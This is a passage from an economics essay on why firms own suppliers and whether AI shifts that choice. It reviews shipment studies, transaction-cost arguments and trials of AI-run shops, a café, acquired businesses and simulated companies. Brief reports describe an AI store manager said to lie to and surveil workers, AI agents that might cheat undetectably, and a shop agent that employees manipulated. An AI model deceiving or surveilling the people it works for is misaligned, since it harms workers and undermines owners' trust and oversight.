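The tests so far assume that a firm owns a supplier in order to use what it produces. *Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2014) checked whether firms do. It combined the US Economic Census, which records which firm owns each factory, mine or warehouse, with a government survey of shipments from 1993 and 1997. The survey gave the value, weight and destination ZIP code for a random sample of each site's shipments.

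They counted two industries as linked if at least 1% of the first industry's sales went to the second. If a firm owned plants in both, they called the plant in the first industry "upstream" and the one in the second "downstream". They counted a shipment from the upstream plant as internal if it went to a ZIP code where the firm owned a downstream plant. The working-paper version, *Why Do Firms Own Production Chains?* (2012), describes a sample of about 67,500 plant-years (one plant observed in one year) and 6.3 million shipments.

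Roughly half of the upstream plants reported no shipments to their own firm's downstream plants. The median plant sent them less than 0.1% of its output by value. Even a plant that shipped more internally than 90% of the others sold over 60% of its output to outsiders.

About 1.2% of the plants, however, shipped only to their own firm, as the older theories predict. These plants were larger than average, so they matter more to the economy than their number suggests. Their size also helps explain why internal shipments made up 16% of the total value shipped by all upstream plants.

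Atalay and colleagues considered several ways the result could be misleading. Factories might have forgotten to report internal deliveries, but the survey instructed them to include these, and answers to a separate census question about transfers between plants were broadly similar. The definition of an internal shipment might also have been too narrow, so they tried wider ones.

Differences in size could also make internal shipments look misleadingly small. Suppose a firm's copper mill produces $100 million of copper a year and its pipe factory needs only $10 million. Even if the mill supplied all the factory's copper, it would still sell 90% of its output to others. For firms with suitable data, the researchers therefore divided internal shipments by the plants' total output or by the amount the firm's own factories used, whichever was smaller. The copper firm would then score 100%. The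 researchers also looked separately at plants that had given a firm its first pair of linked industries when it bought them.

| What the researchers measured | Median internal share | Share with no internal shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments to linked plants in the firm | Under 0.1% | About 50% |
| Shipments to any plant in the firm | 4.9% | 23% |
| Shipments to any county where the firm had a linked plant | 7.2% | 25% |
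| Internal shipments relative to the firm's own needs | 0.3% | 44% |
| Shipments from plants that gave a firm its first linked pair | 0% | 68% |

The last row comes closest to the case of a firm that has just bought its first supplier. About two thirds of the newly bought plants in that row sent nothing to their new owner's downstream plants. There were only about 300 such observations, but the difference from other plants was statistically significant.

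Earlier researchers may also have studied unusual industries. Economists looking for hold-up studied industries where it seemed likely. Atalay and colleagues looked at twelve industries from Lafontaine and Slade's survey, including coal mining, cement and car parts. In those industries, the median internal share was 4.9%, far above the figure for the whole sample, though most output went to outsiders. The theories may explain those industries well but only a small part of ownership in the economy.

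### When firms do favour their own suppliers

Research from India is more favourable to the older theories. Firms there must file an electronic document before moving goods worth more than about $700, even between their own sites. *Within firm supply chains* (Garg, Ghosh and Tan, 2023) uses 86 million of these documents from the state of Karnataka to study the buyer's choices instead of the supplier's. When a site needed a product and its firm owned a supplier large enough to meet at least half of that need, the site bought only from its own firm in 38% of cases, only from outsiders in 58%, and from both in 4%.

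To judge whether 38% is high, they estimated that sites would have used the internal supplier about 2% of the time if the only factors had been distance, state borders and how much each supplier generally sold. Sites were also about nine percentage points less likely to buy internally when the product was traded on an organised exchange, and more likely when it required a lot of research. Both results fit transaction-cost theory. Goods traded on an exchange have many buyers and sellers, so neither side has much chance of a hold-up.

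The Indian and American results conflict less than they seem to. Atalay and colleagues compared what American firms made with what they used, product by product, and found no internal shipments in 60% to 65% of cases, close to the 58% in India. They emphasise that firms often don't use their own suppliers at all, whereas Garg and colleagues emphasise that firms use them far more often than chance would predict. Contracts may also be harder to enforce in India, which would give firms there more reason to supply themselves.

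A later American study, *How Wide Is the Firm Border?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2019), also found that ownership encourages trade. When a plant's firm had one more downstream site in a ZIP code, the effect on the plant's shipments there was the same as cutting the distance by 40%. For example, if the firm had one more site in a town 500 miles away, the plant would ship as much there as it would to a town 300 miles away without the extra site. The effect was larger for distant places, differentiated products and goods that are valuable for their weight.

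Firms prefer their own suppliers when they choose where to buy, but owning a supplier doesn't show that a firm relies on the supplier's output. If an AI-run firm bought a factory that makes robot motors, outsiders would need to know where the motors went before concluding that the firm's robots would contain them. A lack of internal shipments wouldn't prove that the purchase had nothing to do with supply, either. A firm might keep a supplier in reserve for a shortage, or use it to get better prices from others, and shipment records from ordinary years would show little sign of this.

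These studies are better evidence about robots than about electricity or construction. The American survey covered goods from mines, factories, wholesalers and mail-order retailers, and the Indian documents covered only physical goods in transit. Neither measured sales of electricity or building services. A power plant with no connection to the grid can only supply whoever is next to it, so the American median is a poor guide to how its owner would use the plant.

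### Why own a plant and not use its products?

Atalay and colleagues suggest that ownership mainly moves management and know-how between plants. A firm with good managers, useful designs or a strong sales team can get more out of them by applying them to more plants. These things are hard to buy and sell. It is hard to write a contract for good judgement, and buyers can't tell what a piece of knowledge is worth until they have heard it, but by then they have less reason to pay for it.

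On this account, a furniture maker might buy a sawmill because it understands the timber business and thinks it could run the mill well. The mill could go on selling to its old customers. The purchase would resemble buying a second furniture factory in another town, which nobody would expect to supply the first. Knowledge could also flow both ways between the mill and the furniture factory, while wood would travel only from the mill to the factory.

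Some of the evidence fits this explanation. After a takeover, plants began to sell in places that the new owner already served. The share of the acquired plants' sales going to destinations that only the buyer's plants had served before rose from 17.4% to 20.1%, while the share going to destinations that only the seller's other plants had served fell from 14.5% to 11.0%. Plants that joined a production chain also cut their non-production staff by about 5%, perhaps because the new owner's head office took over some of their work.

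Other results are weaker. In the acquired plants, the new owner's products gained sales relative to the old owner's, but their share of total sales fell slightly, from 26.0% to 24.6%. Takeovers also did not make plants much more productive. Plants that firms would later bring into a production chain already produced about a fifth more per hour than others in their industry, and joining the chain added only about 3%. A broader measure of productivity, which also accounts for equipment and materials, fell by about 1%. If the new owners were bringing good management to these plants, one might expect a larger improvement. Atalay and colleagues call their evidence for the transfer of know-how circumstantial.

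Firm size explained most of the differences between plants in production chains and other plants in their industries. Plants in chains produced about 40% more per hour, but only about 4% more after accounting for firm size. Large, successful firms own many plants, and some of these happen to be in industries that supply one another.

### Better firms own more

*Cementing Relationships*, by Hortaçsu and Syverson, tests foreclosure, the idea that firms buy suppliers to keep inputs from their rivals. It follows American cement and ready-mixed concrete plants over several decades. Where cement producers bought concrete plants, concrete prices fell, output rose and new firms entered as often as before. If the producers had bought those plants to squeeze competitors, concrete should have become scarcer and more expensive. More productive firms were also more likely to own both kinds of plant, which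 suggests that integration spread because efficient producers expanded. However, cement is only one industry, and competition authorities may have blocked the most harmful takeovers.

Alfaro and colleagues used data on more than 300,000 manufacturers in 116 countries to test their theory of which stages of production a firm should own. In their model, a firm should own the later stages if its customers are very sensitive to price, and the earlier stages if they are not. As predicted, the stages that firms owned were on average closer to the finished product in industries where customers were more sensitive to price.

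More productive firms also owned more of their inputs in every group of industries. The model predicts this because takeovers have fixed costs, but the pattern would also fit the idea that good management spreads through ownership, which the researchers say their findings don't rule out. They measured ownership, not deliveries, because they inferred which inputs a firm could make from lists of its activities, with at most six activities listed per site.

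### Managers that firms can copy

If ownership spreads good management, an AI-run firm may have reason to own more plants of every kind. A talented human manager can supervise only so many factories, and a firm may struggle to find another as good. An AI-run firm could run another copy of its manager for the price of the computing power. If the copy performed well in an unfamiliar plant, the firm could profit from buying any badly run plant, whether or not it needed the plant's product.

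This inference is untested. It extends an explanation for human-run firms that itself rests on circumstantial evidence, and it assumes that an AI manager's skill carries over from one industry to another. The firm would also need a better AI than other firms could get, because a takeover would improve nothing if every plant owner could rent an equally good manager. Even with a better AI, the firm could rent it out to plant owners instead of buying their plants. It would have to buy them only if renting failed, for instance because the owners refused to follow the AI's decisions or the firm feared that they would copy its methods.

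The inference also gives no special reason to buy suppliers. A firm that wanted to use its management skill more widely would look for badly run businesses it could improve, and these might be hotels or bottling plants as easily as power stations. It might end up owning some of its suppliers only because it had bought so many businesses.

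## Does AI make it cheaper to buy from suppliers or to own them?

An AI good enough to manage a firm's own plants could also bargain with the firm's suppliers. It could therefore lower both the cost of owning suppliers and the cost of buying from them, much as Coase thought the telephone had. Firms would have a new reason to own their suppliers only if AI lowered the cost of owning them by more than the cost of buying from them. Scholars disagree about whether that will happen. Most of them write about firms that people run with the help of AI, and nobody has tested their predictions on AI-run firms.

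### Cheaper search, contracts and checking

Transaction costs are largely the cost of people's time. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out that AI agents could do the searching, negotiating and checking very cheaply. A human buyer might get quotes from five suppliers, while an agent could get them from five hundred and read everything published about each. Agents can also start negotiating more than a year before their owner needs the goods, and keep going long after a person would give up, because they use computing power instead of human time.

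Shahidi and colleagues think AI could change what firms make and what they buy, but they set aside its effect on the cost of production. A firm deciding whether to make its own robot parts has to consider that effect too. They also note that many economists expected the internet to make competing sellers charge the same price, which mostly didn't happen, partly because sellers made prices hard to compare. Suppliers might also make prices hard for AI agents to compare.

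In *The Likely Impact of AI on Vertical Integration* (2025), the business historian Andrew Smith is fairly confident that AI will make most industries less vertically integrated. Work by the economist Thierry Warin persuaded him that AI lowers the cost of managing people inside a firm but lowers the cost of dealing with other firms by more. Smith imagines how General Motors might deal with Fisher Body today. Cameras could count and inspect the car bodies in Fisher's factory, so General Motors could catch faults without owning the factory. AI could also write a contract so complete that Fisher would have little room to exploit General Motors.

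If AI could write complete contracts, the owner's residual control rights would lose their value, since they matter only where a contract has gaps. Some gaps exist because spelling out every contingency takes too much work. In Grossman and Hart's example, a power station could not list every possible impurity in its coal, but an AI could list thousands. Other gaps would remain, because a contract cannot cover a turbine that nobody has invented yet, and a clause requiring careful maintenance does little if a court cannot tell whether the supplier was careful.

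AI might also make promises easier to believe. Hadfield and Koh describe research on programs that read each other's source code before they deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain from cooperating, yet each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Two programs can both cooperate if each is written to do so only when it sees that the other's code will do the same. In principle, a supplier could rule out hold-up by letting an AI agent set its prices and letting the buyer read the agent's code before investing. The promise would hold only if the supplier's owners could not replace the agent. The buyer would also have to understand the code, and today's AI models are much harder to interpret than the simple programs in this research.

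Andrew Smith makes an exception for healthcare and defence, where somebody has to answer for mistakes. He expects more integration there because a buyer may not know how a supplier's AI reached a decision or whether the decision was legal. He also expects more among companies that provide AI infrastructure, because their data and intellectual property give them advantages that grow over time. Such a company might want to own its data and models for that reason, but the same reasoning gives it little reason to own the power plant that supplies it.

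### Many suppliers on one standard

A firm that buys everything from specialists bears the cost of making their work fit together. In *The Headless Firm* (2026), Tassilo Klein and Sebastian Wieczorek argue that AI changes how fast this cost grows. They founded a company that builds software for AI agents in businesses, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

Klein and Wieczorek start with the connections between suppliers. If every supplier's system needs a separate link to every other, *n* suppliers need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. Ten suppliers need 45 links, and 100 need 4,950. If everyone uses one common standard, each supplier connects to it once, so 100 suppliers need only 100 links. Older software standards often failed because they broke whenever one system changed its format. Klein and Wieczorek think AI agents can translate between formats and repair broken links themselves.

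Somebody still has to check the results. Klein and Wieczorek model the cost of checking a job that passes through *k* suppliers as proportional to *k* raised to some power γ. In their model, splitting work among many specialists is sustainable only if γ is less than 1. If γ is 0.5, a job with 16 suppliers costs only four times as much to check as a job with one. Keeping the cost this low requires tests that the firm can reuse from job to job. If each supplier's work can disrupt any other's, the firm may have to check every pair, which means 120 pairs for 16 suppliers.

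They add that specialists can keep up with new knowledge more cheaply. If keeping a set of procedures up to date costs $1 million a year, a specialist with fifty clients can spread that cost at $20,000 each, while a firm that did the work itself would pay the full $1 million. The advantage is greatest in fields such as medicine, law and software, where procedures change quickly.

Klein and Wieczorek expect firms to break up only where knowledge changes fast, switching record systems is cheap and common standards are possible. Where knowledge is stable or production needs a lot of capital, as in manufacturing and infrastructure, they think firms may merge instead. Their case for buying from suppliers rather than owning them is therefore weakest for the suppliers an AI-run firm would need for physical autonomy.

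Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, accept only part of the argument even for software. They study companies that sell specialised AI products to accountants, lawyers and doctors. Such a company can let a customer's own agent replace its screens and menus, but Hydari and Muzaffar advise it to keep control of the parts that make someone answerable for the result, such as an accountant's signature or the records behind an audit. They consider a task suitable for an outside component when the result is easy to check and responsibility for it is easy to hand over.

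They also warn that a common standard does not end dependence, because whoever runs the agent that places the orders can change which suppliers it tries first, or start offering the same service itself. An AI-run firm that rented its purchasing agent from another company could switch easily between suppliers but would still depend on that company to choose among them.

### Cheaper management

AI could favor more integration by making large firms easier to manage and improve. Hadfield and Koh doubt that AI managers would share people's limits on communication and effort, and they suggest that firms run with AI agents may improve as they grow. Developers can train the agents on data from each plant about what works, and the firm can then copy the improvement to all its plants. A firm with twenty plants would learn from a breakdown at any of them. It could also buy such data from independent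 plants, but their owners may not want to help a competitor or may not have recorded what the AI needs.

*Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, makes a similar point, drawing on research into how organisations use experts. An expert's time is scarce, so firms have junior staff handle routine problems and pass only the hard ones up. New experts also take years to train, because much of what an expert knows can't be written down. An AI's skill is stored in the model's numbers, which a firm can copy to other machines. A shortage of senior engineers would then no longer limit how many plants one firm could run, at least for the part of their work that isn't manual.

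AI would also create new costs inside the firm. Hadfield and Koh note that copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes. Twenty copies could all misjudge a warning light on the same day, which twenty human managers would rarely do. Agents might also cheat in ways that people cannot detect. And instructions to an AI, like contracts, can't cover every case. People who work together fill such gaps with shared habits and a sense of what is reasonable, but developers don't yet know how to build agents that do this dependably. A firm that replaces a supplier's contract with instructions to its own AI still relies on an incomplete document, though it can rewrite the instructions without anyone's agreement.

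### How a few broad firms could replace many specialists

If cheaper management leads to larger firms, the change might not be gradual. Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023), in *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*, built a model to explain why internet companies had bought companies in so many industries. Koh's chapter with Hadfield applies the model to AI.

In the model, firms own scarce capabilities, which are things that help a firm compete and that others cannot easily get, such as a delivery network or skill in designing chips. Only some capabilities are valuable in any given market. Two firms can merge, one firm can split in two, and any firm can acquire a capability that nobody owns yet. Firms keep making these moves until no further move would be profitable. Chen and colleagues work out how small and how large the biggest firm could be at that point. They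 find that both limits can jump as the capabilities that are valuable in different markets overlap more.

A simpler model, the random network, helps show why a gradual change can have a sudden effect. Each capability is a dot, and a line joins two dots if some market rewards having both. When there are few lines, the dots form small separate clusters, and a firm has no reason to grow beyond its own cluster. As more lines appear at random, the clusters join. In a very large network, the biggest cluster contains a negligible share of the dots as long as each dot has fewer than one line on average. With an average of 1.1 lines, it contains about 18% of the dots, and with 1.5 lines, about 58%. Real markets are not random, and firms don't merge just because a line exists, so these percentages are not a forecast for the economy.

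Hadfield and Koh suggest two ways AI could cause such a jump. An AI that learns a skill in one industry may be able to use it in others, so more markets would reward the same capability. AI may also make it cheaper for one firm to coordinate very different activities. Both are theoretical, and nobody has estimated how close the economy is to a jump.

A firm that expands into more markets takes over its own suppliers only if the capabilities it already has are valuable in their markets. For example, an AI that schedules server cooling might also be good at scheduling power plant repairs. The model also assumes that capabilities are scarce. If every firm can rent an equally good AI, the remaining scarce things may be sites, permits and factories.

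### Suppliers that are harder to trust

The economist Noah Smith thinks AI could raise the cost of using markets. In *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?* (2026), he cites a BBC report about foreign sellers who used AI-generated pictures and invented histories to pose as small British family businesses. A swindler could use the same tools to invent a supplier, with a website, past customers and reviews, then take a large payment and disappear. A buyer could use AI to catch such frauds, but if the fakes keep improving, the buyer may need the best and most expensive AI.

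Honest suppliers could also become harder to rely on. People's skills and character change slowly, so a buyer who has found a good supplier can expect it to be much the same next year. Noah Smith argues that AI agents have yet to show such consistency over the months or years of a business relationship. A buyer might have to check them repeatedly. A thorough check that costs $50,000 works out to $5,000 a year if done once for a ten-year contract, but $600,000 a year if done every month. Smith therefore thinks that trust may be cheaper to establish inside large companies, and he expects these to grow, alongside many one-person businesses in fields where long-term trust matters less.

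The argument works only if it costs a firm less to make sure it can trust its own agents than to make sure it can trust a supplier's. The firm can choose which model its divisions use, test that model and refuse to change it, whereas a supplier might switch models without warning. But a contract could require the supplier to give notice before changing models. And a firm that rents its AI from a developer does not fully control the model even in its own plants.

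Firms also hesitate to deal with outsiders because they want to protect trade secrets. A carmaker that orders a part from a supplier has to show it the design, and the supplier may also work for a competitor. Chatterji and colleagues ask what would happen if AI became so good at working out other firms' methods that nobody could keep a secret from a trading partner. They think this might change both the costs and the benefits of buying from others, but they don't predict in which direction.

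Whether AI favors owning a supplier depends on whether ownership would still protect the firm's secrets. Suppose a carmaker's design for a part is a secret worth $50 million, with a 10% chance of leaking if the carmaker makes the part itself and a 40% chance if it buys the part. Buying then adds an expected loss of $15 million. If AI raises the chance of a leak to 80% for a bought part but leaves it at 10% for a part made in-house, the added loss grows to $35 million and owning the supplier becomes more attractive. If competitors' AI can work out the design from the finished car, the chance may be 80% either way. Buying then adds no expected loss, so protecting the secret is no reason to own the supplier.

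### What earlier technologies did

The cost of communication has fallen sharply several times, with different results for firms. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), the historian Alfred Chandler credited the railway, the telegraph and the telephone with the rise of large integrated companies in the decades around 1900. Managers could now coordinate distant factories and warehouses by wire, and companies such as Standard Oil and DuPont did so on a huge scale. Richard Langlois, writing from about 2000, thought such companies had been a temporary answer to the poor markets of their time. As computers and communications improved, buying from specialists became easier, and many firms stopped doing everything themselves. Andrew Smith bases his prediction about AI partly on Langlois's account.

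Chandler and Langlois both explain past events, and neither gives a rule for predicting whether a new technology will resemble the telegraph or the computer. But if Langlois is right, a technology that makes firms easier to manage should lead to more ownership where good suppliers are hard to find, and to less where buyers can already choose among many.

Evidence from France supports the prediction that firms will buy more from suppliers, at least for one technology. Broadband reached different parts of the country at different times in the 2000s, so researchers could compare firms with and without it. Bergeaud and co-authors (2023), quoted by Noah Smith, found that firms with broadband spent more on outsourcing and employed people in a narrower range of occupations. This is much stronger evidence than a historical narrative, but it concerns in-house jobs such as accounting, which a firm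 can outsource without selling its factories.

American trucking is a more useful comparison, because it involves expensive machines. Companies began to fit lorries with on-board computers in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Baker and Hubbard, in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), studied how this affected whether manufacturers and other firms with goods to move used their own lorries or hired a haulage company. Some features recorded how drivers drove, which gave them better incentives and led firms to use their own lorries more. Features that helped dispatchers decide where to send each lorry led firms to hire haulage companies more. This is probably because a haulage company with many customers can send a nearby empty lorry to the next one, so it gains more from knowing where all its lorries are.

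Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, studied whether drivers or haulage companies owned the lorries. Drivers who own their lorries have good reason to treat them gently. Once a computer records their driving, the company can own the lorry and still find out if a driver abuses it. As the computers spread, fewer drivers owned their lorries, especially on long journeys. An early version of the study also found that employed drivers drove better with the computers than without. Baker and Hubbard suggested that such technology may lead to larger firms and fewer independent contractors.

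These results weaken Andrew Smith's argument, which expects cheap monitoring, such as cameras in a supplier's factory, to favour buying from suppliers over owning them. People have less reason to work well as employees than they did as independent suppliers, which is one of the main drawbacks of ownership, and cheap monitoring can make up for this. If Hadfield and Koh are right that developers can build AI workers that do not shirk, an AI-run firm might lose even less by taking over a supplier, provided it could run the supplier with AI.

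### A threshold that can move either way

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) gives a simple formula that shows why AI could make it cheaper either to buy from suppliers or to own them. The formula is about companies choosing between employing their own lawyers and paying law firms, but the arithmetic applies to any input.

A firm needs *q* units of the input a year. It can buy them at a price *p* each, for a total of *pq*. Or it can set up its own department, which has a fixed cost *F* a year however much it produces, plus *c* for each unit. The total is then *F* + *cq*. If *p* is higher than *c*, making the input is cheaper when *q* is above

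*q*\* = *F* / (*p* − *c*)

With a fixed cost of $30 million, an outside price of $100 and an internal unit cost of $70, the threshold is 30 million divided by 30, or 1 million units. If AI cuts the fixed cost to $15 million and the internal unit cost to $65, the outside price may also fall, because suppliers can use AI too. The number of firms that make the input themselves may then grow less than it would if the outside price stayed at $100.

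| | Fixed cost | Internal unit cost | Outside price | Threshold (units a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $30 million | $70 | $100 | 1,000,000 |
| After AI, price falls a little | $15 million | $65 | $90 | 600,000 |
| After AI, price falls further | $15 million | $65 | $80 | 1,000,000 |
| After AI, price falls a lot | $15 million | $65 | $70 | 3,000,000 |

Before AI, a firm that needs 800,000 units a year would buy them. With AI, it would switch to making them if the supplier's price fell only to $90, but would keep buying if the price fell to $80. A firm that needs 2 million would make them before AI and switch to buying if the price fell to $70. At $65 or less, no firm would make the input, however much it needed.

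For small changes, the percentage change in the threshold is the percentage change in *F* minus the percentage change in the gap between *p* and *c*. If AI cut all three costs by 30%, the threshold would not change, since $21 million divided by $21 is still 1 million. The effect therefore depends on which costs AI cuts most. The gap is also a small difference between two larger numbers, so a modest error in forecasting the price can change whether buying or owning appears cheaper. In the table, a fall in the price from $80 to $70 triples the threshold.

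If an AI-run firm uses AI well and its suppliers do not, its own costs fall while the outside price stays high, as in the second row of the table. Under the formula, this suggests that it would have more reason than other firms to own its suppliers. Cotra thought that AI companies could integrate in this situation. If suppliers automate just as quickly and compete on price, the last row is more likely, and the firm has less reason to own them than it had before AI.

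Suppliers that automate may still keep their prices up. Zhang and colleagues show that a top law firm's most profitable price can rise when cheaper rivals improve. In their model, a firm that loses 2% of its business for each extra dollar on its price should charge $50 above cost. This 2% might be the average of two equally large groups of work, one that shrinks by 1% for each extra dollar and one that shrinks by 3%. If cheaper rivals take much of the price-sensitive work, leaving it as only a quarter of the firm's business, the average falls to 1.5% and the most profitable markup rises to about $67. AI could therefore make a supplier more expensive for a buyer with difficult needs.

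So far, AI has not led American companies to employ a noticeably larger share of the country's lawyers. According to Zhang and colleagues, 28.7% of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal industry in 2019, and 29.0% did in 2024. Individuals, who can write their own court papers with a chatbot without setting up a legal department, are representing themselves more often. In fiscal 2025, someone did so in 16.8% of federal civil cases that did not involve prisoners, after that share had ranged from 9.5% to 12.1% for nearly two decades.

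The companies may have had a different reason to wait, since the best AI model fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks in an October 2026 test of complex legal work. Employment figures could also miss some of the change, because a company's existing lawyers may use AI to do work the company used to buy. Zhang, Esposito and Yang all work for micro1, which publishes tests of legal AI, but their figures on employment and court cases don't depend on those tests.

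### Which arguments apply to power plants and factories?

Most of this literature is about services and software, where people's time is the main cost and AI can do much of the work directly. Producing electricity and machines also takes fuel, steel and land. AI can help firms use these more efficiently, but it cannot replace them.

Suppose the starting costs in the threshold formula are the same, but $24 million of the $30 million fixed cost is interest and depreciation on equipment, and $6 million is management. Of the $70 unit cost, $60 is materials and $10 is labour. If AI halves only the management and labour costs, the fixed cost falls to $27 million and the unit cost to $65. The threshold then falls from 1 million units to about 770,000 if suppliers keep charging $100, or to 900,000 if they cut their price by $5. This is a much smaller drop than when AI halved the whole fixed cost.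 The threshold would fall further if AI also made the equipment cheaper to build.

Savings on search and paperwork are small compared with the cost of physical inputs. If a firm spends $5 million on advisers to negotiate electricity contracts worth $2 billion, an AI that did their work for free would save 0.25% of the contracts' value. Writing better contracts could be worth far more than negotiating them more cheaply, for example if it prevented a long dispute. But an AI cannot negotiate away asset specificity, such as that of a gas plant with no grid connection.

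Noah Smith's worry about invented suppliers applies less to a power plant, which a buyer can visit and whose output it can measure, than to things that are hard to inspect, such as maintenance records or the software inside a robot. His point about inconsistent agents could matter whenever an AI makes decisions for a supplier under a twenty-year contract, because the buyer would be relying on a succession of different models.

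The arguments about management apply better to physical suppliers, since power plants and factories have managers too. However, until robots can do the physical work, a firm that copies an AI manager to run a new plant still has to hire, supervise and keep technicians there, as any other owner would.

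## What do AI managers do now, and would they want ownership for its own sake?

Most theories of backward integration assume that firms pursue profit. An AI manager might pursue something else, or pursue profit badly. A few small trials show how AI managers behave when they have money to spend and suppliers to deal with. The published accounts mention no AI manager that bought a supplier or built its own capacity, but few of these managers could have afforded to.

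### Shops and a café

The AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, began with a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* described a trial in which the company's model Claude ran the shop for about a month and lost money. Anthropic later recalled that employees had talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss. The Decoder reported that newer models and better tools had made the shop profitable by December 2025, though people could still manipulate the AI and it still made legal mistakes.

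Andon Labs later opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by the agent Luna. The company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that makes the decisions and delegates purchasing, customer messages and logistics to other agents. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. A system error also led Luna to try to hire someone in Afghanistan, according to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of a policy it had written.

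By September only $60,000 of the money was left, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) collected accounts from reporters who visited. One wrote that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. A clerk told another reporter that it was almost as if he ran the shop and an AI had a checklist. By these accounts, Andon Market is a borderline case of an AI-run firm.

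Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini model, has run Andon Labs' café in Stockholm since April 2026, with a starting budget of just over $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries. Human baristas make the coffee. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited memory, which no longer included earlier orders.

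By May the café had taken in about $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, though The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs. It was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

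Both agents bought their supplies in the ordinary way or got them on terms that committed them to even less. In the post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna reported that it had made consignment deals, under which a shop pays for goods only after selling them. It told Sherwood News that it might rent out space at the back of the shop. These choices tie up less money than buying stock outright, let alone buying a supplier. But they are weak evidence of what the agents would prefer, because neither had the money to buy a bakery or a power plant. In September Andon Labs began to offer its system to other businesses through a waiting list, so larger trials may follow.

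### Companies that somebody bought for an AI to run

Skyfall AI, another San Francisco startup, buys existing businesses and puts its own AI in charge of them. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) described the company's original plan in July. The AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while people would only sign the purchase documents, set up bank accounts and file taxes. This would give it much more control than earlier "AI CEOs" such as Tang Yu, which the Chinese company NetDragon appointed in 2022. According to PYMNTS, Tang Yu only supported human executives' decisions.

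Steve-001, the system Skyfall launched in November 2026, leaves people with more power than the plan suggested. A human owner sets its direction and writes rules about what it may do. Before each action, software checks the rules and then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner could allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones.

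Skyfall AI's Steve-001 runs three small online businesses. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another's was 3% below its level when Skyfall bought the business. The company said this second business had been losing revenue for five years before it stabilised. The third had been on the system for only a week. All these figures come from the company, cover only a few months and aren't compared with similar businesses run by people, so they don't show how much of the change the AI caused.

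Skyfall's announcement describes how Steve-001 improved customer emails and resolved a dispute between two of its agents over a website update. It reports no decision about suppliers, equipment or hiring. Skyfall plans to spend $2 million on five more startups, but Steve-001 did not make that decision. Software businesses would also be a poor test of backward integration, because most rent their servers and need few other physical inputs.

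### Simulated companies

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave AI managers more money and more freedom. It had 16 AI models each run a simulated software company for 500 days, with three tries per model. Each model began with $1 million and no customers, and its score was the cash it held at the end. The models could set prices, buy advertising, fund research, negotiate with large customers and pay for computing capacity. For comparison, the researchers also ran the company on fixed rules, without AI.

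| Manager | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | $15.8 million | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, the best of the other 13 | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

The rules had an advantage, because the researchers tried many settings and kept the best. The models also dated from mid-2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, the strongest model went bankrupt in one run out of three, which suggests that an owner would have been unwise to let it commit money to a power plant for twenty years.

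The models could not hire anyone, choose between suppliers or take over another company. They could only decide how much capacity to pay for. But their behaviour is relevant to whether AI managers want large firms. In their best runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gained many customers early, let the number fall to zero well before the end, and still finished with more cash than they had started with, which a manager attached to size would not do. However, unlike most real firms, their companies had a known final day, and the score counted only the cash left on that day, so winding the company down was a reasonable way to win.

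*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) describes a different benchmark with the same name, which tested how five models moved resources around a company while four advisers disagreed. The more a model engaged with the conflicting advice, the more moderate its decisions became. Nobody has tested whether this carries over to decisions about suppliers, but if it does, an AI manager might choose a long contract or a minority stake where a bolder manager would buy the supplier.

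### Managers who expand firms for their own benefit

Human managers sometimes buy companies that their shareholders would be better off without. Michael Jensen explained why in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986). Free cash flow is the money a firm has left after paying for every project that earns more than shareholders could earn elsewhere. Managers can return this money to shareholders, but spending it makes the firm larger, and managers of larger firms tend to have higher pay, more prestige and more promotions to offer their staff.

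Suppose a firm has $200 million of free cash flow, which its shareholders could invest elsewhere at 8%. If the manager uses it to buy a power plant that earns 5%, the shareholders lose $6 million a year, but the manager runs a bigger firm. Jensen's main example was the American oil industry after prices rose in the 1970s. Oil companies had more cash than good uses for it, and spent some of it on businesses they knew little about, including a retail chain. He thought debt helped prevent this, because managers have to pay interest before they can spend money on anything else.

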